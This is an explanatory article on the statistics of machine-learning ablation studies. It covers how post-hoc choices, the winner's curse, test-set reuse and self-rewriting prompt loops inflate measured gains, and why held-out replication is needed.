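# Exploratory and Confirmatory Ablations in Machine Learning: Why Design Choices Made After Seeing the Data Need a Held-Out Replication

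## What makes an ablation exploratory or confirmatory?

An ablation tests what a component contributes to a machine-learning system by removing, replacing or adding that component and measuring how the system's performance changes. How far a reader can trust the result depends partly on when the researchers made their choices. An ablation is exploratory if they chose the component or the scoring method after looking at the results, and confirmatory if they settled everything beforehand. Confirmatory ablations are stronger evidence, but readers cannot identify them from the numbers alone because both kinds may produce the same table.

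### How an ablation works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. A baseline is the system a researcher compares a new one against. Most machine-learning systems draw random numbers while they train or run. The random seed is the number that starts the sequence, and the same system will usually score a little differently with another seed.

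A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs until a task is finished. Suppose one keeps a memory note, a short text file listing what it has already tried, and its developers want to know whether the note helps. They run the agent on a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, first with the note and then without it, changing nothing else. It solves 58 tasks with the note and 52 without. The ablation effect is the score with the component minus the score without it, measured on the same items, so here it is six percentage points.

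Because the two runs share their tasks, the developers can compare them task by task. Let aᵢ be 1 if the agent solves task i with the note and 0 if it fails, and let bᵢ be the same for the agent without the note. The ablation effect is the average of the paired differences:

Δ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Suppose the agent solves 46 tasks both with and without the note, and fails 36 both ways. Those 82 tasks contribute nothing to Δ. Of the other 18, the agent solves 12 only with the note and 6 only without it, so Δ is (12 − 6)/100, or six points. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, since a hard task is hard for both versions and its difficulty cancels out. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is about 4.2 points here. It would be about 7.0 if each version had been tested on a separate set of 100 tasks. Even with pairing, a six-point difference with a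 standard error of 4.2 is only weak evidence that the note helps. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, recommends paired comparisons wherever the design allows them, and several seeds for every version.

One way to examine several components is leave-one-out, which starts from the full system and removes one component at a time. *YouRA* (2026), which presents an AI agent for carrying out research projects, uses this design. Each of its four ablated versions lacks one component: the layer of external tools, the step in which the agent reflects and redesigns its work, the persistent record of the project's state, or the separate high-level controller. Each version ran on ten tasks with three language models, which gives 30 matched pairs per component. All four removals lowered the overall score, and all four drops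 remained statistically significant after a correction for four tests, but the results did not establish which component matters most.

Add-one-in instead starts at the baseline and adds components in turn. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, includes an exercise built on such a table. A model that handles images and text scores 61.2 at baseline, 66.2 with module A, 67.2 with A and B, and 67.7 with A, B and C. The steps of 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points may not reflect each module's worth, because the table has no row for B without A. B may do little, or A may already provide most of the gain that B would give alone. Leave-one-out can mislead in a similar way when two components do the same job, because removing either one barely lowers the score while the other is still there.

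Krishnamachari also describes the component swap, which replaces a component with a simpler or off-the-shelf one, and considers it the most rigorous design where a natural substitute exists. Changing a component seems to be more common than removing it. In *AblationBench*, a test of how well language models plan ablations, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) extracted 230 ablations from published papers. Of these, 59% modified a component and 41% removed one.

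The word "ablation" comes from biology and surgery, where it means removing tissue, and from experiments that removed part of a brain to learn what that part did. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied it to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech understanding, printed in 1975. Newell reasoned that engineers knew how they had built each component but not how much each one added to the whole. Some later work is closer to the brain experiments. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) ran ablations on two quite different vision networks to study how the networks organize what they have learned.

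### The same experiment, before and after the data

A result is exploratory if someone chose its hypothesis, design or analysis with knowledge of the data that produced it. A test is confirmatory if the researchers fixed the hypothesis, design, analysis and decision rule before they saw its data. A post-hoc choice is any decision about a component, metric, subset or comparison that someone makes after seeing the results it concerns.

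These definitions are close to the ones that Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) gathered from psychology, biology, medicine and other fields in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*. They found rough agreement on two marks of confirmatory work: researchers state the hypothesis first, and they test it on data other than the data that suggested it. Using a significance test is not one of the marks, since a researcher can correctly run one on the same data that suggested the hypothesis.

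The memory note can illustrate three grades. In the first, the developers fix every choice before the first run. They build the note while working on other tasks and write down in advance that they will compare the agent with and without it on all 100 tasks, score each version by the share of tasks it solves, and keep the note if the gain is at least five points. The gain is six points, so they report it and keep the note.

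Now suppose that the developers follow the same plan and find the same six-point gain, but then sort the tasks by length. Among the 40 long tasks, the agent solves nine only with the note and two only without it. Among the 60 short tasks, the counts are three and four. The developers report that the note adds 17.5 points on long tasks. A plausible explanation is that an agent has more to forget on a long task. The plan specified the component and the metric, but the developers chose the subset based on the results. If the gain had been on short tasks, they could probably have found a plausible explanation for that too.

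The developers might also invent the whole ablation afterwards. Reading the transcripts, they notice that in successful runs the note often contains a list of commands that failed. They hadn't thought of that list as a component before, but now they define it as one, remove it from the note and rerun the same 100 tasks. The number solved falls from 58 to 53, and they report that the failure list is worth five points. The rerun produced new scores without the list, but the tasks and the scores with the list are the same ones that gave them the idea.

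Both late findings may be true. To test either one properly, the developers would freeze the definition (how many files make a task long, what counts as a failure list) and run the comparison on tasks that were not used to arrive at the finding. The code and arithmetic would stay the same, but the change of data would be enough to make the ablation confirmatory instead of exploratory.

One study can contain both exploratory and confirmatory results. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), an experiment on safety interventions in groups of AI agents working in 16 languages, had a first stage of 480 planned runs and a second of 720. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses after analyzing the first stage and before starting the second. They class the first stage as exploratory for sorting results into groups on one index, but confirmatory for another measure. Because of its timing, the registration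 can support a confirmatory label only for the second stage, so the label in the first stage needs another justification.

Researchers can also label individual arms, the versions being compared. *The Little Scientist* (2026), a study of what scientific method adds to a language-model agent, lists versions without predictions, without a persistent memory of causal mechanisms and without reviews of failed predictions. It also lists an arm that forces the agent to fill in a worksheet, with a note that this arm is exploratory and that the disclosure was retroactive. Labeling the specific arm is more useful to a reader than giving the whole paper one label.

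### Why ablations tend to come late

By the time developers have a finished system to ablate, they have usually tried many variants on a benchmark and kept whatever raised the score. If they then ablate a component on the same benchmark, they compare a version they tuned on those items with one that nobody tuned. This biases the comparison in the component's favor, even if they had always planned to run that ablation.

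*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes an automated research system that chooses its ablations after seeing results. The system first searches for a good program and selects a winner. In a phase called "Retrospective Evidence Generation", an agent then compares the winner's code with the initial program and proposes ablations, each with an explicit hypothesis and each meant to isolate one innovation. A separate agent filters the proposals for relevance, feasibility and whether they change only one thing. This is careful ablation design, and the hypotheses precede the ablation runs, but the list of things to ablate comes from a program that was selected for its results, and the ablations concern the same task.

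The motive for running an ablation also matters. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), a study of models that locate objects in images, observes that ablation studies often justify design choices in retrospect. They show that a new module has a measurable benefit, but explain less about how the model works internally.

Reviewers also ask for ablations. Abramovich and Chechik searched about 89,100 reviews of some 22,800 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, from 2023 to 2025. Nearly half of the submissions had at least one review that mentioned ablations. The researchers found 5,960 papers for which a reviewer had proposed a specific missing ablation, and included 350 of them in the benchmark. In a check of 50 papers, the papers' authors had accepted the proposal as valid in 41 cases and added the experiment in their reply or a later revision.

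An ablation that a reviewer requests is hard to classify. The reviewer doesn't know how it will come out, which somewhat protects against choosing it for its result. But the reviewer has read the main results, and the authors usually run the extra experiment on a benchmark they already know, while a decision on their paper is pending. The authors also have some choice over which versions to show. One task in *Act As a Real Researcher* addresses this last problem by requiring an AI agent to inspect 150 experiment logs, work out which ablation configurations are missing, and judge whether the gaps amount to cherry-picking.

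### Hypotheses after the fact, and forking paths

Psychologists call one way of hiding a post-hoc choice HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known." Kerr coined the term in *HARKing* (1998) and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it all along. The developers of the coding agent would be doing this if they saw the 17.5 points and then opened their paper with "We hypothesized that memory would help most on long tasks." Sorting the tasks by length is legitimate, but it would be wrong to claim that they had predicted the result. Lange and colleagues point out that HARKing need not be deliberate, because hindsight makes people feel that they expected what they found.

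Researchers disagree about how much harm HARKing does. Kerr suspected that its harms outweigh its benefits but conceded that the question was complex and needed research. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2019) argued that the twelve potential harms on Kerr's list are misconceived or lack evidence. For ablations, it is enough to know that a subset picked because its gain is high will tend to show too high a gain, which is true whoever is right about HARKing in general.

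The difficulty remains even when researchers report their hypotheses honestly or run only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013) describe four ways of arriving at a test in *The garden of forking paths*. In their notation, T is the test statistic, y is the data, and φ is the set of choices about what to include and how to compare it.

| How the test came about | Notation | The memory note |
|---|---|---|
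| There is only one possible test | T(y) | Share solved over all tasks, with no options to choose among |
| The researcher picks a test beforehand | T(y; φ) | The developers write down "long tasks only" before any run |
| The researcher runs one test, but the data guided the choice | T(y; φ(y)) | They see where the gain fell, then test long tasks only |
| The researcher runs many tests and reports the best | T(y; φ_best(y)) | They test every subset and publish the largest gain |

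Gelman and Loken think researchers usually run only one test, but would have run a different one if the data had been different. They write this as T(y; φ(y)), where the analysis choices φ depend on the data y. Researchers tend to hear this criticism as an accusation that they ran many tests and published the best one, and they reply, often truthfully, that they ran only one. But a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, so calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done with other data. If they would have made a different comparison, the reported p-value is for a procedure they did not follow, in which the comparison was fixed in advance.

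Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better at arithmetic when the problem concerns health care or the military. The effect might appear only among men, because men are more ideological, or only among women, because women are more sensitive to context, and either pattern would fit the theory. Similarly, the claim "the note helps the agent" could be supported by a higher share of solved tasks, fewer steps per task, a gain on long tasks alone, or a gain with the weaker of two language models.

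In a blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), Gelman argued that decisions about preparing the data also create forking paths. For an agent benchmark, these would include how to treat runs that crash or time out, and whether a half-working patch is a success. If researchers settle these questions after seeing which answer favors the component, the analysis depends on the data, even if the paper reports only one comparison.

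Gelman and Loken add that making choices after seeing the data would not be a huge problem where real differences are large, samples are large and measurement is precise. If deleting the memory note took the agent from 58 solved tasks to five, it would not matter when the developers chose their subset. Many ablation effects are much smaller than that, including the one- and half-point steps in the add-one-in table above.

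### How sharp is the line?

Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, argue that most current empirical work in the field is set up as confirmatory research but should be considered exploratory. Most comparisons of methods appear in the paper that introduces one of them. The people running the comparison know their own method best and want it to win, and they may use only a few datasets. Herrmann and colleagues think adding significance tests to such a design improves little. They want more exploratory research that aims at understanding instead of higher scores, along with more neutral comparisons and replications. Their claim about "most" work is a judgment based on a wide reading of the literature rather than a count.

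In biostatistics, a neighboring field, Lange and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Herrmann's, surveyed 115 articles from two journals. None of the articles described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated explicit hypotheses. In 106 of them, at least one of the evaluated methods was proposed in the same article. Lange and colleagues give three reasons to treat such evaluations as exploratory in nearly all cases: there is little or no earlier evidence from which to plan a proper test, the inventors are not neutral, and data that guided the invention often reappear in the evaluation. They call exploratory findings presented as confirmatory "pseudo-confirmatory". They suspect that such findings are fairly common but cannot say how common, because the articles report so little about how the work proceeded. The survey is indirect evidence for machine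 learning, since 87% of the articles studied their methods on simulated data alone.

The same paper argues that the two modes are the ends of a continuum, using examples from its authors' own work. One study, on combining two techniques for finding clusters in data, had only loose expectations to guide it and sits near the exploratory end. The other compared methods for predicting cancer survival. The researchers specified much of the design in advance, including the datasets, methods and software, but still had to make some decisions along the way. Herrmann and colleagues report that, in a follow-up, changing the selection of datasets, the metric and the way of averaging could give any method almost any rank, even a simple baseline. Studies are rarely planned entirely in advance, so knowing which decisions were made before seeing the data, and which after, is more informative than knowing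 that an ablation was planned. In the long-task example, the component and the metric were chosen before seeing the data, and the subset was chosen after.

Feest and Devezer, in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, object to an influential account from psychology that defines exploration as analysis devised after seeing the data. They find it too narrow because exploring a subject also involves designing experiments, building models and working out concepts, often drawing on a good deal of theory. Nobody, they remark, would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or equipment. They also find the account too broad because it accepts any invalid statistical test that the researcher labels exploratory. In their view, exploratory research varies conditions systematically in an area where the concepts are still unsettled. By that standard, a leave-one-out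 sweep over every component, planned in full detail, could be excellent exploration, while the failure list that the developers spotted in a few transcripts would hardly qualify.

This is a good objection to the word "exploratory" and to the low standard it can excuse, but it does not remove the dependence between a claim and its data. Feest and Devezer say that they do not aim to settle whether retrospective analysis can confirm a hypothesis. They support openness about how researchers reached their results and warn that unprincipled searching is likely to produce spurious findings. Whether the scores on these 100 tasks influenced the choice of component, metric, subset or comparison is a factual question that researchers can answer without a theory of good exploration. In the sense that matters for ablations, "exploratory" describes the relation between one claim and one set of data. It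 does not judge the quality of the research or excuse a careless design.

Feest and Devezer also maintain that data can support a hypothesis whether or not anyone registered the analysis, provided the researcher is honest. That seems right, and it fits the definitions above. A dated plan is evidence about the order of events. Developers who settled everything beforehand have run a confirmatory ablation even if they never filed the plan, though outsiders then have only their word for it.

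## Why does a component chosen after seeing the results look better than it is?

Whether developers choose a component before or after seeing the results matters because every measured effect combines the component's real effect with luck. If they choose it beforehand, luck may raise or lower its score, and over many such tests these errors balance out. If they pick the component with the best score, it is probably good, but luck probably also raised its score, and only the real effect will carry over to new tasks.

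### The noise in one measured effect

Let δ be the true effect of a component: the difference it would make, on average, over an endless supply of tasks of the same kind. The effect Δ measured on a benchmark's n tasks is then

Δ = δ + noise

The size of the noise depends on the disagreement rate q, the share of tasks that one version solves and the other fails. A single task's difference is +1 or −1 with probability q and otherwise 0, so its square averages q and its variance is q − δ². Averaging over n tasks divides the variance by n, which gives a standard error of

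e = √((q − δ²)/n) ≈ √(q/n)

The δ² hardly matters for small effects. The coding agent's results with and without the memory note differed on 18 of 100 tasks, and √(0.18/100) is the 4.2 points given earlier. With 200 tasks and results that differ on 20% of them, e is √(0.20/200), or 3.2 points. A useless component would therefore often show a gain or loss of about three points. If an agent's runs vary at random, its results will differ on some tasks even when nothing has been changed, which raises q and therefore the noise.

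When developers compare several variants with one baseline, part of the noise is common to all of them. If the benchmark happens to contain tasks that the baseline handles unusually badly, every variant looks better by the same amount. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a study of systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score better, split the noise variance into this shared part and a part that belongs to each variant alone:

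e² = e_shared² + e_own²

Developers can estimate the split from their task-by-task results. The own part, e_own², is half the variance of the per-task difference between two variants, divided by n. If two variants disagree with each other on 20% of tasks, and each disagrees with the baseline equally often, e_own² is about 0.10/200, or half the total. In Hu and Tang's runs, the own part was between 44% and 60% of the total.

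The shared part moves all the variants up or down together, so it doesn't affect which one wins. Only the part specific to each variant can make a mediocre variant rank first.

### The largest of several measured effects

Suppose the developers test K variants and report the one with the largest measured effect. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that this figure cannot be too low on average. Let W be the variant with the largest measured effect and B the variant with the largest true effect. Then

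Δ_W − δ_W ≥ Δ_W − δ_B ≥ Δ_B − δ_B

The left inequality holds because no variant is truly better than B, and the right one because no variant measured better than W. The last expression is B's noise. B does not depend on the data, so its noise averages zero, and the winner's overstatement must average zero or more. That average is zero only in special cases, such as when the best variant always wins. The proof requires each variant's measurement to be unbiased before selection, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the noise or whether the variants' errors are independent.

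If K variants have no real effect, their measured effects differ only through their own noise, which is close to normally distributed for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks. Choosing the best one then overstates its effect by e_own × κ_K on average, where e_own is the standard deviation of that noise and κ_K is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of κ_K is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

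Usually the variants do differ. Let s be the standard deviation of their true effects. Their measured effects then spread around their common average with variance σ² = s² + e_own². The share of that variance that is real is

h² = s²/σ²

If true effects and noise are both normal, a variant that measures some distance above the average is truly above it by h² times that distance, on average. The winner's expected lead over the average variant is σκ_K as measured and h²σκ_K in truth. Hu and Tang's formula for the overstatement is the difference between them:

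overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ_K

Their full formula also adds the average of the shared error, which is zero on tasks that nobody has used for an earlier choice. The normality assumption can also fail. In their experiments, a few rewrites were disastrous, and in those cases the formula tended to overestimate the winner's real merit.

### Ten variants of a memory note

Suppose the developers write ten versions of the memory note and compare each with the agent that has no note, on the same 200 tasks. Each version disagrees with the baseline on 20% of the tasks, and half the noise variance is shared. The true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two points, so some notes help, some hurt, and few do either by more than four points. In percentage points, the calculation runs as follows:

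- Total noise variance: e² = 0.20/200 = 0.001, which is 10 square points.
- Own noise variance: e_own² = 10/2 = 5.
- Measured spread: σ² = 2² + 5 = 9, so σ = 3.
- Real share: h² = 4/9, or about 0.44.
- Winner's expected measured gain: 3 × 1.54 = 4.62 points.
- Winner's expected true gain: (4/9) × 4.62 = 2.05 points.
- Overstatement: (5/9) × 4.62 = 2.57 points.

On average, then, the winning note appears to add about nine solved tasks in 200, but only about four of them reflect a lasting gain. The selection was still worthwhile, since a note picked at random would have gained nothing on average. Had the developers known the true effects, they could have picked a note that added 3.08 points on average (2 × 1.54), so choosing the wrong note because of noise reduced the average gain by about one point.

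In *Valuing Winners*, a paper on business experiments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish these two losses: regret, which is the shortfall from picking the wrong variant, and the error in the winner's reported value. A team that only has to decide which note to ship needs to keep regret low, and picking the highest score usually does that. An ablation table also reports the size of an effect, so the 2.57 points matter there.

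If none of the ten notes has any effect, σ falls to √5, or 2.24, and the winner still shows a gain of 3.44 points. It would be hard to tell the two situations apart from the scores. The standard deviation of the measured effects should be 3 points if the notes differ and 2.24 if they don't, but ten values are only enough to estimate it to within about a quarter of its size.

In the next table, only the number of variants changes. The last column gives √(2 ln K), a common approximation to κ_K.

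| Variants (K) | κ_K | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain | Measured gain if no variant works | √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.15 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 3.03 |

Trying more variants raises the winner's true gain and the overstatement in the same proportion, so luck accounts for 56% of the measured gain in every row. A larger benchmark lowers that share. With 800 tasks instead of 200, the best of ten notes would have a smaller measured gain, 3.5 points, but a larger true gain, 2.7 points.

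### Why the usual shortcut is too large

A common quick estimate of the bias is σ√(2 ln K), where σ is the standard error of a single comparison. For ten useless notes (K = 10), this gives 3.16 × 2.15 = 6.8 points, about twice the correct 3.4.

The approximation itself contributes a factor of 1.4 to this excess, or half of it in multiplicative terms. Hu and Tang note that √(2 ln K) is close to κ_K only when K is large. Most ablation studies compare a handful of variants, and even at 100 variants the approximation is about a fifth too high, so it is a poor estimate, though a safe upper limit.

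The other factor of 1.4 comes from treating all the noise as specific to the variant. Ben-Haim's notes reproduce an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler's 2006 paper on this bias in business decisions. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the option that looks better is overrated on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so choosing between them adds no bias.

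Scores on a common benchmark fall somewhere in between. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Given their accuracies, that figure would have been 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Variants of one agent share a model and most of their code, so they are likely to agree at least as often as classifiers built by different teams.

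The shortcut can greatly overestimate inflation. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 systems on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the shortcut would put their inflation near 5.8 points. Xu and colleagues estimated it at 0.9 points by repeatedly redrawing tasks from the benchmark and ranking the systems again. In a simulation fitted to the same leaderboard, where they knew the true scores, the winner's average inflation was 1.4 points. The shortcut's figure is too high because the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and because most of the 173 were too far below the top to win by luck. Only 13 were in the group that the data could not clearly separate from the leaders.

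The same method put the inflation of the leader's score at 3.9 points on a benchmark with 50 tasks. When the contenders are equally good, this bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires four times as many tasks.

Real differences between the variants also reduce the bias, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they replaced the results after a reader spotted an error. The corrected bias is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise when the true values are equal, 0.54 when neighboring values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases, and Ben-Haim's notes still show those figures. *A Flexible Defense Against the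 Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a corrected confidence interval that likewise approaches the ordinary one as the winner's lead grows.

### Keeping only what passes

A developer who tests only one change can still overstate its effect by keeping it only if it beats the baseline, because this rule favors changes whose scores were raised by chance over those whose scores were lowered.

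Hu and Tang work out a simple case in which a change truly lowers the score by one standard error. Over all possible benchmarks, its measured effect is correct on average, but in the 16% of cases where the measured effect is above zero, it is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors. With the example's standard error of 3.2 points, the developers would keep a change that appears to add 1.7 points on average but actually lowers the score by 3.2.

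A stricter filter lets fewer bad changes through, but it further exaggerates the gains of those that pass. Suppose a note truly adds two points. If the developers report it whenever it scores above zero, the reported gain averages 3.4 points. If they report it only when it reaches the usual 5% significance level, the measured gain must be at least 6.2 points, more than three times the true gain. That happens about 9% of the time, and the reported gain then averages 7.7 points.

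These filters can add to the bias from choosing the best of several variants. In the ten-note example, the winner nearly always scores above zero, so requiring a positive score changes little. When most proposals are harmful, the requirement adds substantially to the bias.

### Writing a fix for tasks one has already read

Developers usually think of a new component after seeing the system fail. Suppose they read the transcripts from the 200 tasks and notice that the agent failed five tasks by calling an outdated command in one software library. They add a line about the command to the memory note and rerun the benchmark, and the agent solves all five. The measured gain is 2.5 points. If only one in 200 tasks outside the benchmark involves that library, the true gain is half a point.

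The developers tried one variant, so κ_K is zero and the best-of-K formula predicts no bias. They also applied no filter and would have reported a loss just as readily. The measured effect is still too high because they wrote the component to suit these tasks, so the noise no longer averages zero even before anyone makes a selection. Hu and Tang note that their model leaves this out. In their main study, they drew the failures shown to the system from a separate pool of 256 items, so that a rewrite could not be tailored to the items used to score it.

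Random variation between runs further inflates the component's apparent benefit if the developers rerun only the tasks that failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, and the unchanged agent would solve a few of them on a second attempt. None of the failed tasks can get worse, so every accidental change counts as an improvement. Rerunning the tasks that succeeded would reveal a similar number of accidental losses.

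The harm depends on how general the fix is. A line about one command may not help on any other task, while a rule to read error messages before retrying could help on most tasks. Both fixes repair the failures that the developers saw, so the score on the tasks where those failures occurred cannot show which fix is more general.

### Many rounds on one set

Most systems develop over many rounds. The developers accept a change, treat the improved system as the new baseline, and test the next idea on the same tasks. That new baseline, the incumbent, now owes part of its score to luck on those tasks. When someone compares a new candidate with it,

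measured gain = true gain + candidate's inflation − incumbent's inflation

where inflation is the score on the selection set minus the true score. After one round of the ten-note example, the winning note has raised the system's inflation by 2.6 points on average. Suppose the next idea is truly two points better than that note and has no luck of its own. It will measure 0.6 points worse, and the developers will throw it away.

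Hu and Tang call this possibility lock-in. They caution that the bar hardly rises when a candidate is a small edit of the incumbent, because the candidate will give mostly the same answers and inherit much of the incumbent's luck. Their evidence is consistent with lock-in but does not isolate it. When their systems reused a set of 16 items, changes they accepted over an already selected incumbent overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points expected from the formula on fresh items.

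Although the overstatement per change is smaller, the errors add up, because each accepted change adds its full overstatement to the inflation in the system's measured performance. Over many rounds, developers can come to overrate their system while also rejecting some ideas that would have improved it.

Reusing a test set also lets information about its items leak into the design. Mania and colleagues compare the limits on error with and without this leak. With n test items, the largest error across k models grows roughly as √(log k / n) if the models were not adapted to the test set, but can grow as √(k/n) if they were designed in light of earlier scores. Going from ten models to a thousand multiplies the first quantity by about 1.7 and the second by ten.

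A contrived example shows how the worse rate arises. Someone generates many rules that guess yes or no at random, keeps those that score slightly above 50% on the test set, and combines them by majority vote. Each surviving rule happens to be right slightly more often than not on these items, and voting combines these small advantages. The combination therefore scores well on the test set but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary research exploits a test set much less efficiently, and Mania and colleagues note that tests on new versions of well-known image benchmarks showed little overfitting from years of reusing the originals. They attribute this partly to the similarity between models.

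### Older names for the same problem

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. The students with the best marks in one exam will, on average, do less well in the next, because some of them were lucky the first time. Animal breeders express the same idea as R = h²S. If the selected parents exceed the herd's average by S, their offspring exceed it on average by R, which is only the heritable share, h², of S. Hu and Tang's result takes the symbol h² from this equation and reduces to it when the variants share no noise. The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

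Smith and Winkler introduced the term "optimizer's curse" for decisions in general. A company that always chooses the project with the highest estimated value should expect that project to return less than estimated, even if its analysts are unbiased about each project. In a blog post called *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) recalls publishing a paper with much the same content, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", a year after theirs.

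The standard treatment in machine learning is Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010), which studies the practice of choosing a model's settings by comparing scores on a limited sample. In one experiment, they generated 1,000 small datasets from a known source, so that they could calculate each model's true error, and had a program tune the settings step by step. The error estimate that guided the tuning kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose as the program began to fit chance features of the sample. Choosing by score can therefore make a system look better than it is, and can eventually make it worse.

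Another of their experiments is close to an ablation. They compared two versions of a classifier that labels new examples by their similarity to known ones. The simple version uses one scale for all input features, and the richer version tunes a separate scale for each. The simple version is a special case of the richer one, so with perfect tuning the extra scales could never hurt. On eight of thirteen datasets, the richer version had a worse average test error despite a better average score on the criterion used for tuning. A researcher who relied on the tuning score would therefore have kept the extra scales, even on a heart-disease dataset where the richer version's test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

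Cawley and Talbot also measured the effect of tuning on all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Compared with tuning separately inside each split, this made the error look lower on all thirteen datasets, even though the classifier had only two settings to tune. On eleven of them, the difference was more than twice its standard error. The bias was often as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms, and it reached 1.2 percentage points on a breast-cancer dataset.

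Choosing a component after seeing the results biases its score upward, and this bias cancels out of a comparison only if it affects every method equally. Cawley and Talbot tested another common shortcut, reusing settings tuned on the first few splits, and found that the bias significantly favored one of two classifiers on five of the thirteen datasets. In a further experiment, the shortcut improved measured performance most when the method for choosing settings was least reliable. The same problem arises when an ablation compares a tuned component with an untuned alternative, because subtracting one score from the other removes only the bias they share.

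## How large is the inflation when one dataset guides the whole search?

The best-of-K formula describes a single choice, but a real search involves many choices made on the same items. Researchers can measure the resulting inflation by also scoring the systems on items that the search never used. Two studies from 2026 did this and got very different results. Language models that rewrote their own instructions, guided by 16 items, ended with scores 13 to 20 percentage points too high. For software that chose among standard prediction models, usually guided by thousands of items, choosing on the test data raised scores by only about a quarter of a point. A third study found large apparent gains in a model that had not changed.

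### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang built a simple search loop around small language models from the Qwen family. A model starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, it receives its current instruction and four examples it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on a selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. The loop runs for 20 rounds on the same selection set.

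The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). To estimate the true accuracy, Hu and Tang scored the instructions on 600 held-out items per task. Their main study used selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 items, with eight random seeds for each size. The table gives averages in percentage points. "1.5B" and "7B" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

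| Model and task | Final inflation, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The inflation was 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items and 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The drop was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just short of significance on Banking77. The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on GSM8K. On Banking77, the loops found nothing useful with any number of items, even though the 16-item scores rose by 12.5 points.

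In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every proposed instruction on held-out items, not just the ones that the loop kept. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, at least 75% of the time on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. A larger model's rewrites were not much better. After the first rewrite, then, the loop is mostly choosing among bad changes, and with 16 items it can barely distinguish between them. The winner's true lead over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

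### A loss that did not recur

An exploratory study with three seeds per setting came before the main study. In it, the 16-item loops on Banking77 ended 5.4 points below their starting instruction on held-out items, although their selection scores had risen. All five changes that the loops accepted were harmful. Three more runs with different software for running the model lost 3.8 points. The system appeared to be making itself worse in both sets of runs.

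Other work made the finding plausible. In *PACE* (2026), a study of agents that edit themselves, greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run. When the researchers checked these changes with the model's randomness switched off, 72% to 100% were not real improvements. Held-out accuracy fell by 4.9 points for the smallest agent and by an average of 3.1 points for a middle-sized one, though the latter fall varied widely between seeds. The largest agent had no net loss.

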